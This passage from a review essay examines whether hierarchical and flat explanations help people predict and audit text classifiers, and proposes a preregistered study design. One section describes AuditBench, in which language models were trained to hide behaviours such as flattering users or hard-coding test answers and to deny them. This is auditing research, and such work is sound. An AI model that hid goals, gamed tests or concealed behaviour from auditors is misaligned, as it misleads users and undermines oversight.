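| Correct answers recognised | 84% | 79% |
| Wrong answers recognised | 55% | 72% |

Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights should still improve people's overall accuracy, because models are usually right. On these figures, that holds if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. But overall accuracy is the wrong measure for an audit, because if a model were right 95% of the time, a checker who accepted every answer unread would be 95% accurate and find no mistakes. The share of wrong answers that students missed is a better measure, and highlights raised it from 28% to 45%.

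*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested highlights that show a language model's uncertainty, which is different from what the scores in a text classifier's explanation mean. In the study, 192 people saw medical questions with answers from a language model, half of which were wrong. One group saw each word shaded a darker red the less certain the model had been about it. This group agreed with the model 73% of the time, compared with 67% for people who saw no uncertainty scores, although the shading should have made them more cautious. They were also no more accurate.

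Another group saw a diagram linking the model's main claim to the arguments for and against it, with an uncertainty score for each. This was the study's closest display to a hierarchy. The diagram didn't change how often people agreed with the model, but they followed the answer's web links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% without the diagram, and did fewer web searches. One participant didn't check because the tool seemed to have summarised all the key information. The displays also differed in how they calculated uncertainty, so the structure may not have been the cause. Still, a detailed tree could plausibly have the same effect on an auditor, who might study it instead of running the classifier on an edited text.

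Text without highlights can also mislead readers. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring uncertainty in parts of an answer, cautions that readers may assume someone has checked this text, but it did not test this on readers.

### Whether satisfaction matters

Designers can reply that even the most faithful explanation is useless if people dislike it too much to use it. Buçinca and colleagues partly agree, writing that preference and trust may predict whether people will pay attention to an explanation when they have a choice. They want ratings to accompany measures of performance, not replace them. The trust rankings that ACD and SOC won are therefore mildly encouraging, since they suggest that people with technical training might be willing to use such pictures.

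But willingness to use a tool is better measured by giving people real work and recording how often they open the tool and whether they keep using it after the first day. Ratings can help a designer choose between two displays that work equally well. In the food experiment, a designer who relied on ratings alone would have chosen the ingredient lists, and users would have missed more of the AI's mistakes.

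## Do explanations help people find a model's faults?

Someone auditing a text classifier may want to catch individual wrong decisions or find a systematic fault. A moderator checking whether a removed post really broke the rules can often judge by reading the post, without knowing how the classifier works. A systematic fault, such as the newsgroup classifier's reliance on "Posting", affects many decisions and can produce right answers for bad reasons. To find one, an auditor has to learn what the classifier does across many texts, including those it labels correctly. An explanation could therefore help with one of these tasks and not the other.

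### Catching one wrong decision

In principle, an explanation exposes a wrong decision by showing bad reasons for it. If a classifier calls a review positive and the only highlighted word is "Tuesday", the reader should doubt the label. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether explanations help a person and a model to be more accurate together than either is alone. They had noticed that in earlier studies that reported benefits, the models were much more accurate than the participants. Explanations could therefore raise people's scores just by persuading them to agree with the model, even though the model alone would have scored higher still.

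Bansal and colleagues matched the model's accuracy to people's so that people had a fair chance of correcting it. They chose 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews on which a classifier was right 84% of the time, and 20 law school admission questions on which a similar model was right 65% of the time. The study had 1,626 participants. For the reviews, some saw the model's answer and its confidence, and others also saw words highlighted by LIME or phrases that a researcher had highlighted by hand.

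On the beer reviews, people scored 82% on their own and 89% when they saw the model's answers and confidence, which was also better than the model alone. Adding LIME highlights for the predicted label gave 88%. No form of explanation significantly improved on confidence alone in any of the three tasks. The hand-made highlights did no better than LIME's, so LIME's choice of words was probably not the only reason for the poor result.

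These averages combine opposite effects. On the beer reviews and admission questions, people who saw an explanation of the model's answer did better when the answer was right and worse when it was wrong. This is called over-reliance. An explanation makes people more likely to agree with the model whether or not it is right, so they accept more of its wrong answers. This happened even though participants were told after every review whether they had been right, and people who check models in practice usually don't get that feedback.

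The book reviews were an exception, where explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see those mistakes unaided and then relied on the model less. Each set of reviews contained only eight wrong labels, so one or two unusually obvious mistakes could also account for the difference.

Some participants saw highlights in two colours, one for each label. Like a hierarchical explanation, these showed evidence on both sides. In a pilot study they caused less over-reliance than highlights for the predicted label alone, but they did not raise overall accuracy in the pilot or the main study. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which studied language models, similarly reports no evidence that people became more accurate when they saw arguments for both possible answers.

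The model's confidence was a much simpler aid. In each set of reviews, seven of the eight wrong labels were on the 25 reviews the classifier was less confident about. Someone who reread only those 25 could have caught all but one of the mistakes without looking at an explanation.

People have more trouble when they cannot judge the text themselves. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked crowd workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, a task people can barely do. The classifier added up word weights, and the highlights showed the ten words with the largest weights in shades of blue. Each row for people comes from 80 workers who judged 20 reviews each.

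| What people saw with the review | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 51.1% |
| The classifier's label | 61.9% |
| The label and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| The label and a statement that the classifier is 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| Classifier alone | 87% |

Without the classifier's label, the highlights improved people's accuracy only slightly. With the label, they mainly made people more likely to follow it. People agreed with the classifier 78.7% of the time with real highlights and 73.4% with random ones. Even the random highlights raised agreement significantly above showing the label alone, so some of the effect came from the presence of highlighting, regardless of what it marked.

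The published figures also imply that people in this group missed about three-quarters of the classifier's mistakes. The classifier is right 87% of the time, so people can reach 72.5% accuracy and 78.7% agreement only if they accept about 79% of its correct labels and 74% of its wrong ones. Lai and Tan found no significant difference between how often this group accepted right and wrong labels, although they did find one in the group with random highlights.

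### Choosing and repairing a classifier

Explanations have done better with systematic faults, at least those that show up in single words. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME with people, using two versions of the newsgroup classifier. They trained the first on the original messages and the second on messages from which they had removed many words that would not be useful elsewhere. The first version scored higher on the usual measure, accuracy on unseen newsgroup messages (94.0% against 88.6%). But it was the worse classifier, with lower accuracy on web pages about Christianity and atheism (57.3% against 69.0%).

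Ribeiro and colleagues showed crowd workers two classifiers' explanations of six messages, with up to six words in each explanation, and asked which classifier would work better in the real world. They report that people chose well with LIME and also with a simpler method that removes the most influential words one at a time. The choice of messages mattered as well as the explanation method, because people did better when an algorithm picked messages that together covered many important words than when the messages were random.

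In another experiment, workers marked words that the original classifier should not use, and the researchers retrained it without them. The workers did this for three rounds, which took under 11 minutes of work in total. By the end, they had removed about 200 words and the classifier was more accurate on the web pages. The workers had no expertise in machine learning and did not know about the web pages.

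Neither experiment included people who saw the messages without explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study whose participants missed the problems in these messages even after reading many of the classifier's mistakes, which suggests that the highlighted words helped. But the tasks also gave participants a strong hint, because people choosing between the two classifiers knew that one was worse, as in ACD's test of choosing the better model, and the workers who removed words knew that some words did not belong.

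A third experiment used photographs. The researchers deliberately trained a classifier to label any animal in front of snow a wolf, and showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. At first, 12 students mentioned snow or the background as a possible reason for the predictions, and 10 trusted the classifier. After they saw explanations of the same photographs, 25 mentioned the snow or background and 3 trusted the classifier. No group looked twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from the second look.

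*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) asked people to judge the parts of a classifier instead of its individual predictions. The study's small convolutional networks reduced each text to 30 numbers, called features, before choosing a label. For each feature, the researchers drew a cloud of the short phrases that raised its value most. Ten crowd workers said which label the phrases suggested. If the majority disagreed with how the network used the feature, the researchers switched that feature off and retrained the final step.

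With the newsgroup messages, this removed about 14 of the 30 features. F1, an accuracy measure, fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on other newsgroup messages but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on the web pages. Many of the words that had counted as evidence of atheism were people's names, such as "Keith" and "Gregg".

The results for gender bias were mixed. In a classifier that sorted biographies into surgeons and nurses, the workers' choices reduced a measure of the gap in false positives between men and women from 0.250 to 0.163, and the matching measure for false negatives from 0.338 to 0.149. In a classifier that detected abusive language, the same procedure increased gender bias, probably in part because workers left on some features that responded to phrases such as "these girls are terrible", which are abusive but also mention women. When one annotator switched off every feature with gendered words,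 most of the bias measures improved, but F1 fell by up to 4%.

Layers might help in this case. A phrase cloud shows "these girls are terrible" as a single item, and its obvious hostility can distract from the word "girls". A hierarchical explanation would also score "girls" by itself, so an auditor could see whether the classifier treated the word as evidence of abuse. The FIND experiments did not include such a display. Workers also knew from their instructions that gendered words should not count as evidence, so they already knew which fault to look for.

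### Faults that nobody suspects

Nobody has a complete list of an ordinary classifier's faults, so researchers can't be sure whether an auditor who reports that it relies on the word "girls" is right, or whether one who reports no faults has missed any. Researchers can remove this doubt by planting a fault. They train a model on altered data, edit inputs to confirm that it relies on what they planted, and keep a model without the fault for comparison. They can then count how often auditors find the fault and how often they report it in the model that doesn't have it. Auditors can't score well on this test by knowing the right labels or liking the explanation.

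Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tried to plant faults in models that classified hand X-rays, knee X-rays or photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as faulty only if making the same change to other images caused it to reclassify more than 85% of them as that class.

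In their human study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model. Some had been warned about possible faults. Everyone saw the model's predictions, either without an explanation or with a saliency map, scores for named concepts, or the training images that had most influenced the model. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
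|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations led unwarned people to clearly reject the faulty model, and that only concept scores led warned people to do so. The ratings are a little more favourable to explanations than this suggests, because unwarned people who saw saliency maps or concept scores rated the faulty model one point below the sound one, while those without explanations rated the two equally. The explanations raised some doubt, but the faulty model's rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, and an undecided auditor may well let a faulty model through.

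The saliency methods also gave false alarms. When the researchers added the hospital tag to images, the maps often highlighted it even for models that did not rely on it. An auditor who suspected the tag could therefore have wrongly concluded that such a model relied on it.

Being able to confirm a suspected fault does not mean an auditor will find an unsuspected one, because each explanation describes a single input, and a fault is visible only in inputs that trigger it. For example, suppose that "1970s", which the earlier classifier associates with bad films, occurs in 1% of reviews. An auditor who suspects this fault can search for the word and check its score in the first result. An auditor who doesn't suspect it and studies 50 random reviews has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 40% chance of coming across the word, and then still has to notice it. "Posting" was much easier to find because it occurred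 in 22% of messages, so a random set of six would include it about 77% of the time.

A hierarchy does not improve the chance of coming across "1970s", and it adds material to search through. If the 50 reviews had 20 words each, HEDGE would produce 1,950 coloured blocks, while highlighting individual words would produce 1,000. The extra blocks would be worth reading only if they made a fault easier to recognise.

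Adebayo and colleagues tested only images, and they refer readers interested in text to *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), which tests how well four common scoring methods reveal classifiers' reliance on particular words. Some settings that earlier work had dismissed revealed this reliance better than the recommended ones. According to Adebayo and colleagues, the best method depended on the task and the kind of shortcut. This makes it hard to choose a method for a fault that nobody has identified yet. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown faults after all. Both it and the shortcut paper propose ways to score explanation methods. Such scores can show that a fault is visible in an explanation, but human studies are needed to find out whether an auditor will notice it.

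### Checking a language model's reasoning

Recent work on displays has mostly moved from classifiers to the step-by-step reasoning that language models write. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 students each checked ten solutions to school maths problems in one of four formats. Nine of the ten solutions contained a planted error.

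| Format | Correct verdicts | Found the wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Text shown one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Lines of simple code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Graph of connected steps | 85.6% | 85.2% |

Students' verdicts on whether each solution was correct are weak evidence, because a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than any of the four groups did. Finding the wrong step is a better test. The solutions had four to seven steps, so a random guess would have been right at most a quarter of the time. On this test, the graph group scored 19 points higher than the plain-text group.

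However, the graph was not the only difference, because all three interactive formats also added a summary of the problem, matching colours for each quantity, and a panel that kept the question in view. Verdict scores did not differ significantly between the three formats, so these shared features may explain much of the improvement. The paper prints the same overall test statistic for verdicts, wrong steps and response times, which is probably a copying error.

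Of the studies here, this one comes closest to showing that a structured display helps people find errors. But the graph shows how calculations depend on each other, not how words combine into phrases and then a whole text. The students were also checking whether the written arithmetic was right, and they could do that without learning anything about what produced it. The blocks in a hierarchical explanation are claims about the classifier, and a reader cannot check them by reading the text more carefully.

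*ReTrace* (2025) presents a more clearly layered display, which sorts the steps in a model's long reasoning into groups, summarises them, and links each group to the original wording. *ReTrace* concludes from a user study that such visualisations are useful, but the participants worked with fixed examples and tended to have technical backgrounds. A second language model made the groups and summaries, so they could misrepresent the original steps.

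*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a display that marks suspected errors in the reasoning. The display made errors much easier to locate, but users still had to work hard to decide whether a marked step was wrong, particularly when the mistake was a subtle logical one. The automatic detector also marked many correct steps. About 44% of these false alarms occurred because it had misjudged an early step and then marked later steps that depended on it.

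### Audits that compare explanations with other tools

An auditor can also look for faults by giving a model new inputs and reading its outputs. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with tools that read or alter a model's internal numbers. They trained each of 56 language models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests, and not to admit it. The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could make ten guesses about each model's hidden behaviour.

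The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which automatically generated many varied openings for the model to continue. Tools that used the model's internals were all less effective than this. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four points on models with stronger training against confession.

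Relevant evidence did not always lead to a discovery. In one case, a tool pointed to patterns connected with the input and output formats of programming problems. The model's hidden behaviour was to store the answers to test cases in its code, so that the code appeared to solve impossible problems. The auditor asked only general questions about puzzles and code, and missed this behaviour. A person who sees an odd block in a hierarchical explanation could similarly fail to think of the edit that would show what the block means.

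People can find planted faults without knowing what to look for. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 exercise in which three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective. Four teams are too few to show which tools helped, and human teams cannot repeat an exercise once they know the answer, so the newer studies use AI auditors.

Planted faults may also be unusually easy to find. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) took three tools that had helped in such audits and tested them on behaviour that had arisen naturally. One model, for example, misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. An AI predictor had to judge whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour. None of the tools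 improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone.

The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For one tool, only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect got an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour. Attribution scores for groups of words are at least meant to describe effects on the output. But as Karvonen and colleagues point out, someone with access to the model can simply make the edit and observe the result.

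The way researchers plant a fault also affects audit results. *How to train your model organism* (2026) finds that measures of how realistic models with planted faults are correlate with audit results, though it does not establish that realism is the cause. A tool that finds one kind of planted fault may therefore fail on others, as the internal tools did in AuditBench.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, show that an auditor can find planted flaws just by querying a model. They planted one flaw in each of 24 models that predicted outcomes for stroke patients, such as a risk factor that worked in the wrong direction, and added 8 clean models. GPT-6 Astra, which could see only the predictions and did not know that anyone had planted flaws, found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits. A script written for these kinds of flaw found all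 24.

GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed, mostly because the effect was real but too small to count. A similar search would be harder for text, because these models had only 25 inputs, while a text classifier may respond to thousands of words and far more combinations. But an auditor could test each suspected fault with a few edits. A hierarchical explanation may be most useful for suggesting which combinations of words to edit, though it would have to suggest better ones than an automated search does.

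## How a study that could settle the question should be designed

The only experiment to compare a hierarchy with flat scores from the same method had 11 participants. To settle whether the hierarchy helps, a study needs more people, a placebo and a task with right answers. Researchers have already used most of these features in separate studies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects 33 guidelines from fields such as medicine, psychology and economics, and several recent experiments on explanations followed similar rules.

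### A claim that can fail

"Hierarchical pictures help people understand this classifier better than flat ones" is too vague to test. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends stating a result with its population, task, comparison and size. In that form, the claim might read:

> Adults who read English well and have no machine learning training correctly predict this classifier's labels for edited one-sentence film reviews at least 5 percentage points more often when they see HEDGE hierarchies of the original reviews than when they see only the word scores from the hierarchies' bottom row.

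A gain of five percentage points means one extra correct prediction in 20, which is a modest benefit for reading 39 coloured blocks instead of 20. Another team could justify a different figure, as long as they chose it before collecting data.

If the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lies above zero, the layers help. If it lies entirely below 5 points, the claim has failed, although a smaller benefit may exist. If it contains both zero and 5, the question remains open.

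This rule prevents researchers from treating "no significant difference" as "no difference". Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) took the same precaution in *Quality Without Usefulness*, which tested whether written explanations of an energy forecast helped language models judge its errors. They defined effects of up to roughly 5 points in either direction as negligible, and would call an effect absent only if 95% of the probability fell in that range. In one comparison that showed no significant benefit, only 35% of the probability fell in that range, so they could not call the effect absent.

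### Five versions of the same screen

The researchers assign each person at random to one of five groups, or arms. Everyone sees reviews from the same pool, with the classifier's labels and the same layout. Only the picture differs:

- Prediction only: the review in plain text.
- Flat scores: the review with each word in its colour from HEDGE's bottom row.
- Top phrase: the review with its highest-scoring phrase marked, up to five words long.
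- Hierarchy: the full HEDGE picture.
- Placebo hierarchy: the same tree with true word scores but shuffled phrase scores.

| Comparison | What a difference would mean |
|---|---|
| Flat scores and prediction only | Word scores affect people's answers |
| Hierarchy and flat scores (the main test) | Adding the layers matters |
| Hierarchy and top phrase | The whole tree adds something to its best phrase |
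| Hierarchy and placebo | The true phrase scores matter, apart from the look of the tree |
| Placebo and flat scores | Extra layers affect people's answers even when their scores are meaningless |

The bottom row of the hierarchy is the right flat explanation for isolating the effect of the layers, but it may be an unusually poor one, since it shows both words of "not bad" as criticism. A hierarchy could outperform it and still be no better than LIME. A team that wants to recommend a tool to auditors should add LIME as a sixth arm.

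### Building the placebo

A study needs to compare explanations with both no explanation and placebo explanations, and an experiment on pensions shows why. Most experiments use only the first comparison, according to *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018), which also describes a proposal to use placebos instead. The checklist in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) includes both.

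Shymanski, Brue and Sen (*Beyond Satisfaction*, 2025) had 189 people practise choosing the best age to claim a US Social Security pension. A third got informative explanations, a third got placebo explanations with no new information, and a third got none. People found the placebos as satisfying as the informative explanations. In a later test without explanations, the informative group made smaller errors than the placebo group (p = 0.0025), but its advantage over the group with no explanations was less certain (p = 0.07). Satisfaction ratings alone would have missed the benefit, which would also have looked more certain than it was if the study had left out the group with no explanations.

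Shuffled scores make the second problem worse because they are false, not just uninformative like the pension placebos. Someone who trusts a fake tree in which "not bad" is dark red will make wrong predictions. If the hierarchy beats the placebo but only ties with flat scores, the fake scores most likely made people's predictions worse.

To make the placebo for a 20-word review, the researchers shuffle the scores of the 18 phrases between the single words and the whole text. They keep each phrase's new colour the same in every row where the phrase appears. The block for the whole text must keep its true colour, because a mismatch with the label would reveal the placebo. Participants should learn about the placebo when they finish.

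Merging words at random would make a weaker placebo if each random group kept its true score, because the picture would still contain real and possibly useful information about the classifier. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, a randomly chosen sentence and word still raised a simulator's accuracy by 4.0 points, compared with 8.9 points for the highest-scoring ones. Random merging is better for testing whether HEDGE's groups are more useful than random ones.

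### Two tasks

The main task is counterfactual simulation. Each person sees 32 reviews one at a time, with the classifier's label and the visualisation assigned to their study arm, and predicts the label the classifier will give an edited version. The task also uses Hase and Bansal's controls, including requiring an answer every time and showing equal numbers of correct and incorrect classifier labels. Half of the edits change the classifier's output, so someone who always answers "same label" scores 50%.

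How researchers edit the texts can change the result. Hase and Bansal used a program that swapped words for similar ones, and they acknowledge that it often produced sentences no reviewer would write. Hong and Roth altered questions in seven ways, and their volunteers' accuracy before seeing explanations ranged from 36% to 82% depending on the kind of alteration. A study that used only the easiest kind would leave little room for any visualisation to improve accuracy.

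Half of the edits should therefore delete a word or phrase, and half should replace one, for example "not" with "hardly". The people who write the edits should not see the visualisations. The researchers should also discard any edit that leaves exactly the text of one block, because the colour of that block would reveal the answer. For example, deleting "not" from "not bad" leaves "bad", which already has its own coloured block.

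In the second task, people look for faults that the researchers have planted, so the right answers are known. Each person audits four classifiers. Two are sound, one reacts wrongly to a single word, and one reacts wrongly to a pair of words. The last might label any review positive if it contains both "summer" and "train", although neither word alone affects the label. Before the study begins, the researchers confirm each fault by editing texts.

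For each classifier, people see 20 reviews with the pictures assigned to their arm of the study. If the classifier has a trigger, four of the reviews contain it. People can also run ten texts of their own through the classifier, as a real auditor could. They then describe the fault or report that there is none. Graders mark the answers without knowing which picture each person saw, and any fault reported in a sound classifier counts as a false alarm.

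If layers help by showing how words combine, the hierarchy should help people more in finding the faulty pair than in finding the faulty word. Equal improvement on both would suggest another cause, such as more careful reading. The LIME arm would be especially useful here because HEDGE's bottom row barely colours words that matter only together, while LIME would probably highlight both words. Real faults usually appear in fewer than four texts in 20, so this task measures whether people recognise a fault in a text they are shown, not whether they would come across such a text.

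### Choosing the reviews

Each person gets 32 reviews drawn at random from a pool of 320. The pool has to be large because the layers may help a lot on some reviews and not at all on others. Suppose that the benefit varies between reviews with a standard deviation of 15 points. If everyone saw the same 32 reviews, the luck of which reviews the researchers had picked would alone create a margin of error of

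1.96 × 15 / √32 ≈ 5.2 points

and recruiting more people would not reduce it. With 320 reviews, it falls to 1.6 points.

Half of the pool should be reviews in which a negation such as "not" or "never" appears within three words before an opinion word, as identified by published word lists. The other half should come from the remaining reviews. Within each half, the researchers should select reviews at random, apart from balancing right and wrong labels. They should not use HEDGE's interaction scores to divide the reviews, because that would favour reviews for which HEDGE produces striking displays. Accurate classifiers make few mistakes, so the researchers will need several thousand reviews to fill the pool.

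Over-sampling reviews with negation makes an effect easier to detect but can exaggerate its importance. If half the reviews in the study contain negation, and the layers add 8 points on those and nothing on the others, the average gain in the study will be 4 points. If only a fifth of ordinary reviews contain negation, the average gain on ordinary reviews will be 1.6 points. The researchers should report both figures.

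### People, training and time

Researchers can recruit adults without technical training through online panels. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), an experiment on explanation displays, recruited participants this way, and 71% of them reported less than moderate familiarity with AI. Moderators and lawyers would need separate studies. *Principles and Guidelines* estimates that testing whether a benefit differs between groups takes about four times as many people as testing for the benefit itself.

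Participants in every arm get a lesson of the same length, six worked examples and a few practice questions with feedback. Feedback then stops, because further feedback would teach them how the classifier behaves, whichever visualisation they saw.

Excluding people who fail a comprehension check can bias the result if the check comes after random assignment. Suppose that 10% of people fail a check on flat scores and 30% fail a similar check on the hierarchy, because trees are harder to read. Excluding them would leave a more select group of readers in the hierarchy arm, who might score higher for that reason alone. Tests of English, colour vision and understanding of the task should therefore come before random assignment. Questions about reading the visualisation should come afterwards and be analysed as an outcome, and the main analysis should include everyone assigned to an arm.

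The number of people lost to exclusions is hard to predict. *Explanation Navigator* kept 316 of 320 participants, Narayanan and colleagues kept 452 of 600, and *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) kept 342 of 551 in its second study.

The software should record how long people spend on each review. Hierarchies will probably take longer to read, and the extra time could itself improve predictions. Comparing hierarchies with the placebo, which should take about as long to read, is better than adjusting the scores for time afterwards, because the picture itself affects how long people take. A designer would also want to know how much more time people need for each extra correct answer.

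Online participants may ask a chatbot for help, which could distort the scores considerably. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a study of explanation visualisations, 9 of 128 people admitted to answering at random or consulting outside sources. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), people judged whether short texts were by a human or an AI, with written hints about what to look for. They were right 51% of the time, and a language model in their place was right 76% of the time. To discourage and detect outside help, researchers running the new study could display reviews as images, record when participants leave the page, and ask about it at the end, with payment guaranteed whatever the answer.

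### How many people

Hase and Bansal's students made about 63% of their counterfactual predictions correctly before they saw explanations, so 63% is a reasonable guess for the flat arm. The usual aim is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. If every judgement were independent, each arm would need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

judgements, where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. For a rise from 63% to 68%, this gives 7.84 × (0.2331 + 0.2176) / 0.0025, or about 1,410.

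Judgements by the same person are not independent, because some people are better at the task than others. If any two answers from one person have a correlation of 0.05, the number of judgements has to grow by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (32 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.55

Each arm then needs 1,410 × 2.55 ≈ 3,600 judgements, or 113 people making 32 each. Detecting a 10-point gain takes about a quarter as many judgements. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a stricter significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims, which would require more judgements in both cases.

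| Gain to detect | Threshold | Independent judgements per arm | People per arm | People in five arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63% to 73% | 0.05 | 340 | 27 | 135 |
| 63% to 68% | 0.05 | 1,410 | 113 | 565 |
| 63% to 68% | 0.005 | 2,400 | 192 | 960 |

With 113 people per arm, the margin of error on the main comparison is about 3.5 points. An observed gain above 3.5 points would show that the layers help, and one below 1.5 would rule out a 5-point benefit. A gain between those two figures would be inconclusive. If the layers have no effect, the study has an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point benefit.

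The correlation of 0.05 is a guess. If it were 0.10, each arm would need 181 people instead of 113. Asking each person for 64 predictions instead of 32 would reduce each arm by only 21 people and would tire participants. If reviews differ by the 15 points imagined earlier, a study using a pool of 320 reviews would need about 145 people per arm instead of 113.

These numbers are large for the field. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found an average of 34.5 users per study, less than a third of the number proposed here for one arm.

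The fault-finding task has less statistical power because each person audits only two faulty classifiers. If 30% of audits using flat scores succeed, a study with 113 people per arm could reliably detect a rise to about 43%, or to about 48% for the faulty pair alone. A study mainly about auditing would need more people or more classifiers.

### Analysis and preregistration

Treating the 3,600 judgements in each arm as independent would produce far too many false discoveries. With a design effect of 2.55, a test that is supposed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time would raise one about 22% of the time. The usual remedy is a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much people and texts vary as well as the effect of the pictures:

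log(p / (1 − p)) = arm + person + review + (review × arm)

Here p is the chance that a particular person predicts a particular review correctly. The "person" term allows some people to be better at predicting than others, and the "review" term allows some reviews to be harder than others. The last term allows a picture to help more on some reviews than on others. Shu and colleagues used a model of this type for 14,789 judgements by 1,277 people. Their model let the effect of explanations differ between human-written and AI-written texts, but not between individual texts.

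Before recruiting anyone, the researchers should publish a dated plan that fixes the 5-point benchmark, the rules for choosing reviews and making edits, the exclusions and the analysis code. They should run the code on invented data first to catch mistakes. The plan should also name hierarchy against flat scores as the one comparison that decides the claim. The other four comparisons need a correction for multiple tests. Holm's method, for example, compares the smallest of the four p-values with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

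Even with preregistration, a team can design a task that suits its own method. HEDGE's human evaluation probably used such a task. A sceptic of hierarchical explanations should therefore help write the plan and agree in advance what result would change their mind.

### Whether this costs too much

Ju and colleagues ruled out a human study because of its scale and cost. *Explanation Navigator* paid participants $24.40 an hour. At that rate, 565 one-hour sessions would cost about $13,800 and 960 about $23,400, before recruitment fees and payments to people who fail the screening. Free software such as *WebXAII* (2025), a framework for running studies of how people use explanations, could reduce the programming. A study could also use volunteers. Shu and colleagues collected 21,263 judgements from 2,452 unpaid visitors to a research website, although the average visitor made fewer than nine.

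A team without that budget can begin with a pilot of about 30 people. It would expose confusing instructions, show how long the tasks take and give a rough idea of how much people vary. With 15 people in each of two arms, the margin of error is nearly 10 points, so the pilot could not measure the benefit. It could easily show a loss of 3 points when the true effect is a gain of 5.

A within-person design would reduce the required number of participants more. Everyone sees 16 reviews with flat scores and 16 with hierarchies, in random order, so differences in general ability cancel out. If everyone benefits equally, a study with about 84 people could detect a 5-point gain, compared with 226 in two separate arms. If the benefit varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, the study would need about 115. The benefit is likely to vary. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, added explanations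 raised ratings of understanding by 0.35 on average, but the standard deviation between people was 0.49, and a substantial minority had no gain or a loss.

People in a within-person study carry over what they learn from one display to the next. Someone who discovers from a hierarchy that the classifier reverses criticism after "not" will use that knowledge on the next flat picture, which shrinks the measured difference between the two displays. Placebo hierarchies are also easier to spot next to real ones. A within-person study is a good way to decide whether the full experiment is worth running, but it can't replace separate arms.

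Simulated users are cheaper still and can screen out pictures that contain no useful information. They are unreliable for choosing between good displays because they take known shortcuts, such as labelling the reviews themselves. Shu and colleagues' results suggest that even a simulator trained on human decisions has this limitation. Theirs was trained on thousands of real judgements, but it correctly identified which of two explanations of the same text would help people more only 64% of the time. In a further test, people scored 55% with hints written by a model trained on simulated decisions and 64% with hints from a model trained on human ones. Simulated users also cannot test whether people can read the tree.

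### What each claim needs

A team that cannot run the full study can still make narrower claims. The table lists the minimum evidence needed to support each claim.

| Claim | Least evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The picture describes the classifier accurately | Correct advance predictions of the classifier's output on new edits, for texts chosen by a fixed rule |
| People like or trust the picture | Ratings compared with those for flat and placebo pictures |
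| People can read the picture | Correct answers to questions about what it displays |
| Word scores help people predict the classifier | Better counterfactual predictions with flat scores than with the label alone |
| The layers help people predict the classifier | Better predictions with the hierarchy than with its own bottom row |
| The benefit comes from the true phrase scores | The evidence for the previous claim, plus better predictions than with a placebo hierarchy |
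| The hierarchy is better than the flat tools in use | Better predictions than with a strong flat method such as LIME |
| The layers make no useful difference | A confidence interval that excludes any gain or loss large enough to matter |
| The hierarchy helps people find faults | More planted faults found than with flat scores, without more false alarms, when everyone can also test edits |
| The hierarchy helps professional auditors | The same result with professional auditors and texts from their work |
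| Hierarchies help people understand text classifiers in general | Repeated results from independent teams, with several classifiers, tasks and hierarchical methods |
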